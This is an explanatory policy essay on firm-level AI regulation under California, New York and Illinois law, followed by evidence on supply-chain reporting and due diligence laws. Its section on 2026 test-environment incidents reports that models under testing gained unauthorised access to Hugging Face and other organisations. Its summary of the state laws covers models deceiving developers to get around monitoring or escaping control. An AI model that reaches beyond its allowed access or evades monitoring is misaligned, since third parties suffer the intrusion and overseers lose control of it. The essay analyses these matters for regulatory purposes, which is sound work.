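These examples strongly support duties that cover the whole company, but they give less support for using spending to determine which companies are covered. A law could instead require staff vetting and internal controls at any company that had trained one sufficiently large model. The EU's AI Act already partly takes this approach by requiring providers of the largest models to protect them against theft.

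### Banks and medicines

Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI companies to banks and contrast them with drug companies. American regulators approve medicines one at a time. Developing a drug is slow, the process changes little from year to year, and a pill that has left the factory doesn't usually become more dangerous because of something its maker does later. A savings account, by contrast, can become risky overnight if the bank mismanages the rest of its business.

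A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users is more like the savings account. Attackers keep finding new ways around its safeguards, and the company keeps changing its filters, so a safety test from last month may be out of date. The comparison works much less well for models with published weights, which are more like a pill that has left the factory, because the company no longer controls the copies people have downloaded.

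Regulation of products and regulation of firms overlap in practice. Drug regulators inspect factories as well as approving drugs, and financial regulators have rules for particular products as well as for banks.

Financial regulation has both entity-based and activity-based rules. An entity-based rule applies to a firm because of what it is. Bommasani and colleagues note, for example, that banks with at least $250 billion in assets face closer scrutiny from the Federal Reserve. An activity-based rule applies to anyone who does a certain thing, such as selling mortgages, whether or not the seller is a bank.

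Entity-based rules are useful when risks add up. Suppose a bank has $10 billion of capital to absorb losses and four lines of lending, each of which could lose $4 billion in a recession. The bank would survive a $4 billion loss on any one line, so an inspector who looked at each line separately might find nothing wrong. But if all four lost that much together, the bank would lose $16 billion and collapse, and only a rule about the whole bank deals with that risk.

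Activity-based rules apply to any firm that does a certain thing, so they are useful when business can move from one kind of firm to another. Duties on the use of AI in hiring, for example, apply to any employer that uses it that way. If only banks have to follow strict mortgage rules, borrowers may go to other lenders, and the risk moves with them. A law that covers only the largest AI developers has the same weakness, because dangerous work can move to smaller companies.

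### Three state laws that combine the tests

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law whose duties depend on both the model and the company. California's SB 53 (reproduced by the legal database AGORA in *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) has been in force since January 2026. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) both take effect on 1 January 2027, although the most demanding duties in the Illinois law start a year later.

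All three laws start with the model. A company becomes a "frontier developer" if it trains, or starts to train, a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations. It becomes a "large frontier developer", with many more duties, if it and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Four invented companies show how this differs from a $1 billion spending trigger:

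| Company | Largest training run (operations) | Annual revenue | Annual spending on general-purpose AI research | Duties under the state laws | Meets the $1 billion trigger? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot company | 3 × 10^26 | $20 billion | $8 billion | Full | Yes |
| New lab funded by investors | 3 × 10^26 | None | $3 billion | Basic | Yes |
| Maker of many smaller models | 8 × 10^25 | $2 billion | $1.5 billion | None | Yes |
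| Supermarket chain | None | $100 billion | $50 million | None | No |

The new lab could build a model as dangerous as the chatbot company's. The lab would have to report serious incidents and publish basic facts about each model it released, but it wouldn't need a safety framework. The main penalties in California and New York wouldn't apply to it either, because they cover only large developers. Revenue is a poor measure of risk for a company funded by investors, and research spending is a better one.

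#### What the laws require

A large developer must write, publish and follow a framework for managing "catastrophic risk". The laws define this as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

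In the framework, the company must explain how it tests for dangerous capabilities, secures unreleased weights, responds to incidents and governs itself. The framework must also cover internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, the company must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. These duties apply to the company's continuing work, while others apply to each model, such as the duty to publish a report when the company releases a new frontier model or substantially changes an existing one.

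The laws differ mainly in how the state checks compliance:

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Registration of large developers | None | Renewed every two years | Renewed every year |
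| Compulsory independent audit | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty for the main violations | $1 million each | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the source for the Illinois penalties, describes the state's audit requirement as the first of its kind. The auditor must have expertise in frontier model safety and no financial interest in the developer. The developer pays for the audit but can't make the payment depend on the result. It must give the auditor unredacted versions of what it has published and anything else reasonably necessary. The auditor must assess the developer's internal controls, including whether senior staff have the power to carry out the framework.

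This is a real check on the company, but the company writes the framework that the auditor uses. If a framework allows a risky release, the auditor can find that the company complied and still have good reason to worry about the model. (Whether companies follow their published frameworks is a separate matter.)

New York has put its AI office inside its financial regulator and will charge large developers for the office's costs. This should make it easier to hire enough staff than in Colorado, where the legislature funded 0.4 of a post. New York's attorney general, who brings the main penalty cases, announced a dedicated AI unit on 17 November (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). Narayan suggests in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (2026) that states could exchange confidential safety reports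 through a platform that financial regulators already use.

For the chatbot company with $20 billion in revenue, California's maximum fine for one violation is $1 million, or 0.005% of revenue. The EU's maximum is 3%, or $600 million. A large developer may care more about the publicity of a lawsuit than about the California fine.

#### How much of the company they reach

These laws go furthest beyond a rule about released models when they cover internal deployment. They do less about the other risks on Ball and Ramakrishnan's list. The framework must cover the theft of unreleased weights by outsiders or insiders, but the laws don't mention the theft of training methods. A company can drop a safeguard, but it must publish any materially changed framework, with a justification, within 30 days.

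The framework also only has to cover frontier models. A company could run hundreds of smaller models together without having to describe how it manages them, unless a frontier model was part of the danger. California's whistleblower rules are broader and protect safety staff at a frontier developer who report a catastrophic danger from any of its foundation models, including those below the compute threshold.

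It will be hard to tell what these laws achieve. The summaries about internal use are exempt from public records laws. California will publish its first anonymised report on incidents in 2027, New York in 2028 and Illinois in 2029. A difference-in-differences study would need similar companies that the laws don't cover, but the laws are likely to cover nearly all of the handful of leading American developers.

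### The 2026 test-environment incidents

In the summer of 2026, models that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing gained unauthorised access to Hugging Face and other organisations. These incidents are a good test case for firm-level duties because the harm came from the companies' own testing.

The EU's AI Act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market or into service, so a company can reasonably argue that the exemption covers an accident during a test.

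The exemption doesn't extend to testing in real-world conditions, so one possible reply from the Commission is that it doesn't cover the break-in at Hugging Face. But "testing in real-world conditions" refers to planned trials outside the laboratory, so it fits an accidental break-in badly.

The better reply depends on which versions the companies were testing. The Commission's guidelines treat an updated model as the same model. If a tested version came from a model already on sale, the Commission could therefore argue, in the investigations it is reportedly preparing, that the provider's duty to assess and reduce risks had already begun. The argument would be much weaker for an entirely new model.

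A firm-level law can avoid this dispute by requiring the company to run its tests safely, whatever the model's legal status. The American state laws do this in part, because their definition of catastrophic risk includes risks from a model's development, storage and use, with no general exemption for research.

Even so, California's law might not have required either company to report what happened. If nobody was hurt and the damage was well below $1 billion, an incident counts as critical only if the model used deception against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that showed a materially greater catastrophic risk. Deception during an evaluation designed to provoke it doesn't count. A model could therefore break into another company's systems without deceiving its developer, and the developer would have no duty under this law to tell the state. New York and Illinois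 use the same definition, so their shorter reporting deadlines wouldn't apply either.

The frameworks might have helped more. California could fine a company for breaking its own framework if it had promised there to isolate its test environments and hadn't done so. But if the company had promised only to consider isolation, the same incident might not be a violation. A simple improvement would be to require developers to report any unauthorised access by their models to someone else's systems, regardless of the damage.

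The incidents therefore support giving companies duties over their testing. They don't help to choose between a spending trigger and a compute trigger, because OpenAI and Anthropic are large enough to meet a $1 billion spending test and their leading models very probably exceed 10^26 training operations.

### Amodei's plan

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. Two months later, in November, he proposed principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Developers would have to assess their risks and accept outside testing, and evaluators would work inside the companies. The government could block risky training runs. A company that had built a much stronger model would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help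 build the next one.

The plan combines duties on the company with powers over particular models. An evaluator inside the company can see how staff handle an unreleased model and whether they skip a safety review. The power to block training is narrower, since it can stop one dangerous run while the company continues its other research. Amodei opposes a general pause.

The waiting period applies to internal deployment. If a company builds a much stronger model every 180 days, a wait of 60 to 90 days would take up a third to a half of that cycle, although the company could keep using its older models in the meantime. Evaluators would have time to look for harmful tendencies before the new model could pass them on to its successor. But somebody has to decide when a model is "much stronger", so the rule brings back the problem of telling one model from the next.

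The plan relies much less than the state laws do on what companies write about themselves. Evaluators inside OpenAI or Anthropic might have learned of the summer's incidents before the public did. The power to block training would probably have been less useful, because the failures happened during testing.

A plan from the head of a leading AI company involves an obvious conflict of interest. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, responded to the September essay by asking whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. He agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but points out that Anthropic is winning that competition and preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown could suit a company that is already ahead.

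The November plan partly addresses Karpf's criticism, because a government that can block training has power over Anthropic too. It doesn't remove the concern that a leading company might shape the rules to burden its rivals. Setting a high spending threshold would reduce that concern by exempting small competitors.

### Splitting a company to avoid the trigger

A developer might try to escape a firm-level law by splitting itself up. A group that spends $1.8 billion a year on AI research could divide the work among three subsidiaries that each spend $600 million, below the $1 billion trigger.

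Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that other areas of law already deal with companies that split themselves up to avoid legal duties. Banking regulators look at whether companies are under common control, labour law can treat connected businesses as one employer, and courts can sometimes disregard the legal separation between a company and its owners. Ball and Ramakrishnan also expect regulators to notice if a frontier company suddenly splits into three, because very few companies can work at the frontier.

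The reply is convincing for subsidiaries. The state laws already count the revenue of all companies under common control, so a group with $900 million in revenue could not get under the $500 million limit by splitting into three subsidiaries.

Independent partners are harder to cover. Suppose one company pretrains a model with 7 × 10^25 operations, and another, with no common owner, trains it further with 5 × 10^25. The finished model has taken 1.2 × 10^26 operations, which is above the 10^26 threshold, but neither company has used that much itself. California's definition of a frontier developer refers to the computing power that "the person has used", so it may cover neither company. New York and Illinois define a person to include a group acting in concert, which should cover partners who planned the arrangement together. That definition probably wouldn't cover a company that downloaded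 somebody else's published weights and continued training.

### Dangerous models from small companies

The more serious objection is that a small company may build a dangerous model. Bommasani and colleagues call generic thresholds based on the developer "generally undesirable" and give the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example of a small developer with an influential model. They add that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI may be small by some conventional measures, such as number of employees, while a huge company in another industry could exceed a general size threshold even if it is only experimenting with AI.

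A trigger that counts only spending on general-purpose AI research would cover a heavily funded lab with few staff, and it wouldn't cover a company merely because it is huge in another industry. But it would miss a developer that reaches dangerous capabilities cheaply, and this problem gets worse as costs fall. Ball estimated in 2025 that an expensive capability would cost about a tenth as much within roughly a year. At that rate, a capability that costs $1 billion to develop today would cost $100 million next year and $10 million the year after. The law then wouldn't apply to a company that developed the capability by spending a tenth of the trigger amount.

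Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that entity-based regulation may be inadequate if dangerous capabilities spread this widely, and say they have no very good answer. They still think such regulation would be necessary, because the most advanced companies would pose risks of their own. Ball adds that oversight of the frontier lets governments see what many more people will soon be able to do, perhaps about a year in advance by his estimate. This would be worth little unless governments used the time to act on what they learned, for example by protecting hospitals and power grids.

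California's legislature acknowledges in SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or from companies behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and may require more legislation. From 2027, a state department must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions, but the legislature would have to make any changes.

Open-weight models widen the gap. A covered company would have to assess such a model before publishing it, but someone who later stripped out its safeguards would be unlikely to spend or earn enough to be covered. In 2025 Ball thought the benefits of open frontier models probably outweighed the added risks, though he warned that this could change with more powerful models.

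Lowering the spending trigger would burden many harmless companies and still miss individuals. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest separate firm-level rules for smaller companies if only a few of them are building a particular kind of dangerous system. Once many people had such models, governments might consider restricting who could possess or use them. Ball and Ramakrishnan think this would seriously threaten personal liberty and might not work without close international cooperation. They are more confident about large investments in protecting critical infrastructure, which would help even when nobody could identify the developer or the attacker.

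## Did supply-chain reporting laws change conduct?

State AI laws such as California's SB 53 rely heavily on what companies publish about themselves. Governments have tried the same approach to forced labour and armed conflict for more than a decade. A supply-chain reporting law requires a company only to publish what it does about abuses at its suppliers, so a clothing retailer that never checks its factories can comply by saying that it doesn't.

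In theory, a supply-chain reporting law helps workers through five steps. A retailer has to publish its practices, and outsiders read them and compare them with those of other companies. The retailer loses reputation or sales, or fears that it will, so it starts checking its factories. Finally, the checks improve conditions for the workers. If each step worked 70% of the time, independently of the others, the law would help workers in only about 17% of cases (0.7^5 ≈ 0.17).

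Whether the retailer acts depends on how likely somebody is to notice. Suppose checking factories costs $2 million a year and a scandal would cost $30 million. If doing nothing carries a 5% chance of a scandal, the expected loss is $1.5 million, and doing nothing is cheaper. If a campaign group starts reading the company's statements and raises the chance to 10%, the expected loss is $3 million and the checks are worth paying for. A reporting law should therefore work best on companies that campaigners already watch.

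### California's law on forced labour

California's Transparency in Supply Chains Act, passed in 2010, took effect in January 2012. It applies to retailers and manufacturers that do business in the state and have worldwide sales above $100 million. They must describe on their websites what they do about slavery and human trafficking in their direct supply chains, with a conspicuous link from the home page. The description must cover five topics: assessing the risks, auditing suppliers, having direct suppliers certify that their materials comply with local law, holding staff and contractors to company standards, and training. If a company publishes nothing, the state can only ask a court to order it to comply.

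#### Evidence that companies acted

Guoman She (2022) compared companies that the act covered with companies it did not. Boston College's *Mandatory nonfinancial disclosure increases supply chain transparency*, which appears to describe the same study, gives the sample as 1,500 firms from 2005 to 2016, with nearly 10,000 observations, each covering one firm in one year.

According to *Power to the Stakeholders*, a summary by the business school at She's university, HKU, the covered companies did more to check and discipline their suppliers. The suppliers' human rights performance improved by 15%, and they broke labour laws less often. Some companies stopped buying from bad suppliers, and some began buying from good ones.

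The effects were stronger for companies that campaign groups were monitoring, and for those with more socially minded institutional investors, customers who cared more about social issues, or suppliers in countries with a high risk of labour abuse. The theory predicts this pattern, which makes it more convincing than the 15% average alone. However, campaigners may have put more pressure on well-known brands in these years even without California's law, and the same companies would then have improved most. The UK also passed a similar law in 2015, which probably covered some of the same firms.

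Suppliers' average record can improve without conditions improving for any worker. Suppose a retailer has four suppliers, three of which score 80 out of 100 on human rights and one 40. If the retailer replaces the worst supplier with another that already scores 80, the average rises from 70 to 80, a gain of 14%, although no factory has changed. The workers at the dropped factory may lose their jobs. The retailer's conduct has changed, and the threat of losing orders may make other factories improve, but you can't tell from the score alone whether they did. If the set of suppliers changed, the fall in labour-law violations is ambiguous for the same reason.

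Yu (2024) found that companies covered by the act bought more businesses in their own supply chains than comparable companies did, especially businesses further upstream. A retailer that owns a factory can change how the factory treats workers without persuading a supplier. Owning the factory also makes it harder to blame someone else for an abuse.

#### Evidence that the disclosures were thin

For *Mandated Social Disclosure*, Birkey and colleagues examined the websites of 105 retailers in the first ten days of January 2012, just after the act took effect. Of these, 87 had published some disclosure. Most of the 87 mentioned all five topics, but only four gave extensive information on every topic. Nearly half of the 87 lacked the prominent home-page link that the act requires.

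Birkey and colleagues call most of the response symbolic. A symbolic statement might say that a company expects its suppliers to respect human rights, while a substantive one might say that the company audited 300 factories last year and ended contracts with six. Both mention the required topic, but only the second helps a reader compare companies.

The two studies are compatible, partly because She's evidence concerns conduct over several years, while the websites show what retailers wrote in the first few days. A company might also change its conduct and still write very little. If it found a factory using forced labour, it could quietly move its orders elsewhere and publish the same vague statement as before.

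Birkey and colleagues also found that share prices fell in response to the final steps in the act's passage, with larger falls for bigger companies and for clothing and footwear retailers, whose supply chains carry greater risks. Investors seem to have expected the law either to damage these companies' reputations or to make them spend money to prevent that damage. That expectation supports the theory, but it also gives managers a reason to reveal as little as possible. Even so, the clothing and footwear retailers were more likely to publish disclosures and gave more detail.

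The California evidence suggests that a reporting law with almost no penalty changed how some companies chose and supervised suppliers, mainly where outsiders were already applying pressure. When companies disclose little in their statements, outsiders find it hard to extend that pressure to companies they don't already watch.

### Australia and the UK

Australia's Modern Slavery Act 2018 requires organisations with annual revenue of at least A$100 million to publish a yearly statement on modern slavery risks in their operations and supply chains. The government keeps the statements in a public register, so missing statements are much easier to find than under New York City's hiring law. But the act set no fines for failing to report.

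In 2023 a statutory review of the act's first three years found no hard evidence of meaningful change for people in modern slavery. A moderate improvement could easily have gone unnoticed, because forced labour is hidden and nobody had measured it in the relevant factories before and after the act. But even with thousands of published statements, the government could not tell whether the law was working.

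The reviewer recommended penalties and a duty to have a due diligence system. In December 2024 the government accepted 25 of the review's 30 recommendations at least in part or in principle. It also appointed the country's first Anti-Slavery Commissioner, who can promote better practice but can't investigate individual cases. In 2025 it consulted on penalties and clearer reporting rules. Fines would probably increase the number of statements, but they wouldn't make the statements more useful unless the rules also required specific information.

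The UK's Modern Slavery Act 2015 is weaker in one respect, because it expressly lets a company state that it has taken no steps against slavery. The Act applies to businesses with annual turnover of at least £36 million, and an independent review for the government estimated in 2019 that about 40% of them were not complying at all. In July 2025 Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights concluded that the reporting regime was inadequate and called for a law requiring companies to act as well as report.

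### Conflict minerals

The best evidence on outcomes comes from an American law about four minerals: tin, tantalum, tungsten and gold. Manufacturers use them in phones, cars and many other products. Armed groups in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) have made money from these minerals, for example by charging miners to enter a mine. Congress tried to cut off this income through corporate reporting when it passed Section 1502 of the Dodd-Frank Act, a financial reform law, in July 2010.

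The SEC, the securities regulator, issued the detailed rule in 2012, and companies filed their first reports in 2014. A company must work out whether its products need any of the four minerals, then ask where the minerals came from. If it has reason to believe they may have come from the DRC or a neighbouring country, it must investigate their source and how they reached the company. The law requires some investigation as well as publication, but a company can keep buying the minerals whatever it finds.

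The reports soon became less informative than Congress had intended. In 2014 an appeals court held that the government couldn't force companies to state that their products had "not been found to be 'DRC conflict free'", because this violated the companies' freedom of speech. A shopper could have understood that label more easily than a long account of a company's inquiries. In 2017 SEC staff said they would not recommend action against companies that left their due diligence out of their reports. The commission can still enforce the full rule, but some companies have taken the guidance to mean that it won't.

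#### What companies learned

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined a random sample of 100 of the 1,017 reports filed in 2023. GAO's *Conflict Minerals* (2024) estimates that 94% of the companies investigated their minerals beyond the initial inquiry. Of these, 62% still couldn't determine whether the minerals came from the DRC or its neighbours. Another 33% thought that they might have, and none could rule it out. (These estimates have a margin of error of up to ten percentage points.)

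Only 15% of the companies that investigated said whether their minerals had benefited armed groups, and all of those companies said the minerals had not. A company that found its minerals had benefited armed groups would have a strong reason to stop buying them, or to write that it couldn't be sure.

Much of the uncertainty comes from the complexity of supply chains. GAO reports that a company may have about 1,000 suppliers across many tiers, and that components can go back and forth between factories several times. Companies send their suppliers a standard questionnaire, but 43% of companies complained of incomplete or inaccurate answers. Some suppliers list the sources for everything they make, including products the company never bought.

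#### What companies changed

Companies that don't know which country their minerals came from can still buy more carefully. In *The Real Effects of Supply Chain Transparency Regulation*, Baik, Even-Tov and colleagues (2024) collected the lists of smelters (plants that turn ore into metal) that companies published in their reports. Among companies with usable lists, the average share of smelters that had passed an audit for conflict-free sourcing rose from 44.6% in 2014 to 81.9% in 2018.

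The rise probably overstates the change across all companies. Even in 2018, fewer than half of the companies that filed reports named their smelters, and those with good records had the most reason to name them. The share can also rise when existing smelters pass an audit, even if no company changes where it buys. That would still be an improvement if the audits were sound.

Baik and colleagues also tested whether companies responded when people read their reports. They compared how often people downloaded each company's report from the SEC's website with the share of its smelters that were audited two years later. An additional 100 downloads was associated with a share about 1.2 percentage points higher. This is a small effect, since the average report had only 84 downloads a year. At that rate, a company would need about 3,100 extra downloads to account for the whole 37-point rise.

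Download counts miss people who read the reports on companies' own websites or learn about them from campaigners. Still, the figures suggest that public readership of individual reports explains little of the change. Companies may have responded more to large customers, who can demand answers from suppliers directly. One industry representative told GAO that companies continue to report because of market pressure and fear of losing business.

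### Why smelters mattered

Relatively few smelters process the ore from thousands of mines and supply a vast number of manufacturers. They are also the last place where anyone can reliably check the ore's origin. Baik and colleagues explain that melting and refining destroy the mineral and chemical features that could identify where it came from. A phone maker can't test the tin in a circuit board to find out whether an armed group controlled the mine.

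An inspector therefore has to trace the ore before it reaches the smelter. In a typical scheme, workers put ore from an approved mine in a tagged bag, and records track the bag through traders and exporters. An auditor then checks how the smelter buys its ore. The phone maker asks its suppliers which smelters they use and compares the answers with a public list of smelters that have passed the audit.

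This saves a great deal of duplicated work. If each of 1,017 companies had 1,000 suppliers, checking every relationship separately would take about a million checks. Baik and colleagues followed just 301 smelters. One audit of a smelter can inform every company that buys its metal, directly or through others. (Model providers hold a somewhat similar position in AI supply chains.)

Passing an audit also seems to win business for a smelter. After certification, about 23 more companies listed the smelter in their reports, in a comparison that adjusted for fixed differences between smelters and for annual changes in each country. But companies still listed uncertified smelters. By 2018, an average of about 335 companies listed each uncertified smelter, compared with about 436 for each certified one. These counts are an imperfect measure of demand because they don't show how much metal a company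 bought, and a supplier may have named smelters that had nothing to do with that company's products.

The system has several weaknesses:

- The SEC's rule doesn't apply to many of the companies that buy directly from smelters, and some smelters have used this as a reason to leave the audit programmes.
- Smelters treat their sources as commercial secrets. An audit programme may give buyers only a risk category or one combined list of countries for all its smelters, which helps explain how a company can use audited smelters and still not know the origin of its minerals.
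- An audit is only as good as the tags on the ore. GAO cites a 2022 investigation by the campaign group Global Witness, which found that the most widely used scheme had tagged minerals from unapproved mines, some of them occupied by armed groups, as if they came from approved ones.

The smelter bottleneck makes inspection cheaper, but the mines still have to be inspected because an auditor at the smelter can't easily detect false tags. Mine inspections are expensive because many mines are remote and dangerous to visit. According to a Congolese official, inspectors reached only about two-thirds of the country's small-scale mines between 2017 and 2021.

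### Whether violence fell

Baik and colleagues found that violence fell relative to other places after companies began reporting. GAO found no reduction, and its results suggest that violence spread. The two evaluations use the same conflict database but address different questions.

#### A comparison across Africa

Baik and colleagues divided Africa into squares of about 55 by 55 kilometres and followed them from 2010 to 2019, which gave 103,240 observations, each covering one square in one year. They compared the change in conflict after 2014 in mining areas with the change in other areas. They then extended this difference-in-differences method by comparing that gap in the ten countries the law covers (the DRC and nine neighbours) with the gap in the rest of Africa.

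These invented numbers of conflicts show how the calculation works:

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mining areas in covered countries | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Other areas in covered countries | 6 | 8 | +2 |
| Mining areas elsewhere | 5 | 8 | +3 |
| Other areas elsewhere | 4 | 5 | +1 |

The estimated effect is

(0 − 2) − (3 − 1) = −4.

By this method, the law appears to have prevented four conflicts, even though the number of conflicts in the covered mining areas never changed. In the real data, the number of conflicts in covered mining areas was about 35% lower relative to the other areas. This figure comes from the 41,690 observations in squares where the number of conflicts varied over time. The chance of at least one conflict in a year was 3.3 percentage points lower.

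Baik and colleagues warn in a footnote that the actual number of conflicts in covered mining areas may have stayed fairly stable rather than fallen, while it rose in mining areas elsewhere in Africa. Preventing an increase would still be valuable, but the result depends on whether conflict in the covered areas would otherwise have risen as it did elsewhere.

The fall appeared only in countries with weak political institutions. Conflict in the covered countries' mining areas also became less sensitive to rises in mineral prices, which is consistent with armed groups having more trouble selling the minerals they controlled. The data on mines across Africa cover large industrial sites and don't cleanly separate the four minerals from others, so the main result is only indirect evidence about the small-scale mines where armed groups interfere most.

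#### A comparison inside the eastern DRC

GAO focused on those small-scale mines. It tracked 90 territories and cities in the eastern DRC monthly from July 2004 to December 2022, and compared places where the law was likely to matter most with places where it was likely to matter less. It dated the effect from July 2010, when Congress passed the law, because companies and governments began to respond long before the first reports.

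GAO found no evidence that violence had fallen. In the affected territories, violence became more likely the more gold mines a territory had. Before the law, an affected territory with gold mines had about a 14% chance of a violent event in a given month. For a territory with the average number of gold mines, about 75, GAO estimated that the chance rose by 43% to 95%, which would put it at roughly 20% to 28%. GAO describes this as a spread of violence because its preferred measure records whether any violence occurred in a territory, not how much.

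In a separate analysis, GAO found that the law had probably not affected violence in neighbouring countries. The main version of the analysis covered the period only up to August 2015, soon after the start of the period in which Baik and colleagues look for an effect, but a version that continued to the end of 2022 gave a similar result.

| | Baik and colleagues, across Africa | Baik and colleagues, eastern DRC | GAO, eastern DRC |
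|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 2010–2019 | 2010–2019 | July 2004–December 2022 |
| When the effect starts | After 2014 | After 2014 | July 2010 |
| Mines | Large industrial | Small-scale | Small-scale |
| Main comparison | Mining and other areas, inside and outside ten countries | More and less affected territories | More and less affected territories |
| Result | About 35% fewer conflicts relative to other areas | Less conflict with more tin, tantalum and tungsten mines, more with more gold mines | No reduction, and a spread around gold mines |

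#### Why the starting date matters

GAO declined to rely on the 35% result because the study doesn't separate the DRC from its neighbours and its data start in the year Congress passed the law. Baik and colleagues therefore compare one period under the law with another.

Suppose violence in the affected areas stood at 100 before 2010, 150 from 2010 to 2014, and 120 after that, while nothing changed elsewhere. A study that starts in 2010 would correctly find a fall of 20%, but only one that starts earlier, such as in 2004, could show that violence remained above its pre-law level even after that fall.

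The law probably did early damage. Soon after Congress passed it, many companies stopped buying minerals from the region, and the Congolese president banned mining in three eastern provinces for about six months. GAO cites a 2023 study by Jeffrey Bloem, who estimates that the law roughly doubled the probability of conflict in the DRC through 2016. Bloem also found 42% to 51% fewer workers at the tin, tantalum and tungsten mines that researchers visited, and suggests that losing work made joining an armed group more attractive.

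Baik and colleagues chose the later date to measure what the reporting requirement added once companies had to comply. They also ran a check with data from 2007, which supported the assumption that the areas they compared had followed similar trends. This makes their method more credible, but their result is still not an estimate of the law's full effect since 2010.

The SEC objected to GAO's method too. Its staff argued that all of the eastern DRC was subject to the law, so GAO had no unaffected territories for comparison, and that miners had moved between the territories GAO compared. Violence might have risen even more in the affected territories without the law. The staff also said that GAO hadn't shown that Congress's action caused the mining ban.

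GAO replied that the ban and the boycott were responses to the law, so their effects should count as part of the law's total effect. It also found similar trends in the two groups before 2010, and its result for gold held when it ended the analysis in 2016, before a large surge in fighting. These are good answers to the suggestion that an unrelated event explains the result, but they don't fully answer the objection about the ban. If the president had other reasons for the ban, GAO was wrong to attribute its effects to the law.

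Even if the ban was a response to the law, its effects are better evidence about suddenly closing mines than about publishing reports. GAO's estimate is more useful for judging Congress's decision as a whole, while the later period is more useful for judging reporting itself.

#### Where the evaluations agree

The two evaluations agree much more closely when Baik and colleagues look only at small-scale mines in the eastern DRC. They too find that conflict became more likely in affected territories with many gold mines. They estimate that having the average number of gold mines raised a territory's monthly chance of conflict by about 17% from its earlier level, while having the average number of tin, tantalum and tungsten mines lowered it by about 23%.

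The 23% figure is the effect of having those mines, compared with other affected territories that had none. It excludes a general rise of 10.7 percentage points in affected territories relative to the rest of the eastern DRC. Having the average number of tin, tantalum and tungsten mines, about 27, offsets 8.2 points of that rise. A territory with that many mines and no gold would therefore still have seen a rise of about 2.5 points. On these rounded estimates, it would have needed around 36 such mines to offset the whole rise. Baik and colleagues urge caution about the overall effect in the region, where most mines produce gold.

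GAO generally found no reduction in violence around mines for the other three minerals (tin, tantalum and tungsten), but one version of its analysis found less violence in the affected territories with the fewest and the most of these mines. Other evidence suggests that armed groups did lose some control there. Researchers from the International Peace Information Service visited 829 mines from 2021 to 2023 and found armed groups, army units or criminal networks interfering at 35% of the tin, tantalum and tungsten sites and at 55% of the gold sites.

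Armed groups probably moved to gold because it was the easiest mineral to sell. A smuggler can carry gold worth a lot of money in a small bag. Gold also separates easily from the surrounding rock, whereas the other minerals usually leave the mine with rock that can help identify their origin. Most Congolese gold goes to jewellery markets in the Middle East and Asia, where buyers don't have to report to the SEC.

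Even without armed groups, traders have a reason to avoid the official gold market. IMPACT, an organisation that works on mineral supply chains, estimated in 2021 that legally exporting gold from small-scale mines in the DRC cost 12% or 19% of its value, depending on the province. Traders can avoid much of that cost by smuggling the gold into a neighbouring country, and a report by an American electronics company does almost nothing to reduce this incentive.

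## Did mandatory due diligence change conduct?

Under the conflict minerals rule, a company can keep buying from the same sources whatever it learns about them. Legislators in several European countries have tried to remove that option with human rights due diligence laws. A clothing retailer covered by such a law must look for abuses in its own operations and at its suppliers, act on the serious ones and check whether its action worked. If it doesn't, it may have to answer to a court or a public authority.

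Human rights due diligence comes from voluntary international standards. *Towards Mandatory Human Rights Due Diligence* (Lafarre and Rombouts, 2022) describes the six steps recommended by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. A company builds human rights into its policies and management, identifies the harm it may cause, stops or prevents that harm, tracks the results, publishes what it has done and helps to repair any damage. A reporting law requires only the fifth step, publication.

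Even the stricter laws require only a reasonable effort, so a retailer can comply and still have a supplier that uses forced labour. Somebody has to decide whether the effort was reasonable, so enforcement matters more than it does under a law that requires only a statement.

France passed the first general law of this kind in 2017, and Germany and Norway followed in 2021.

### France's law, from plan to damages

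The French law applies to companies that, two years running, have at least 5,000 employees in France or 10,000 worldwide, counting their subsidiaries. The Paris court that hears these cases reprints the main provisions in a press release, Tribunal judiciaire de Paris' *Jugement du 12 mars 2026 dans l’affaire dite « Yves Rocher »* (2026). Each company must publish a "vigilance plan" and carry it out. The plan has five parts:

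- a map that identifies, analyses and ranks the risks of serious harm to human rights, health and safety, and the environment
- regular checks on subsidiaries, and on subcontractors and suppliers with which the company has an established commercial relationship
- action to reduce the risks and prevent serious harm
- a channel for complaints and warnings, which the company sets up together with its trade unions
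- a system for tracking these measures and judging whether they work.

The phrase "established commercial relationship" excludes much of a long supply chain. A phone maker would have to check the firm that regularly sells it circuit boards, but usually not the mine that produced the tin.

No public authority supervises the plans, but anyone with a legitimate interest, such as a union, a campaign group or an injured worker, can send the company a formal notice. If the company hasn't complied after three months, that person can ask a court to order it to comply, with a penalty for delay if necessary. Victims can also sue the company for damages for harm that it would have prevented by doing its duty.

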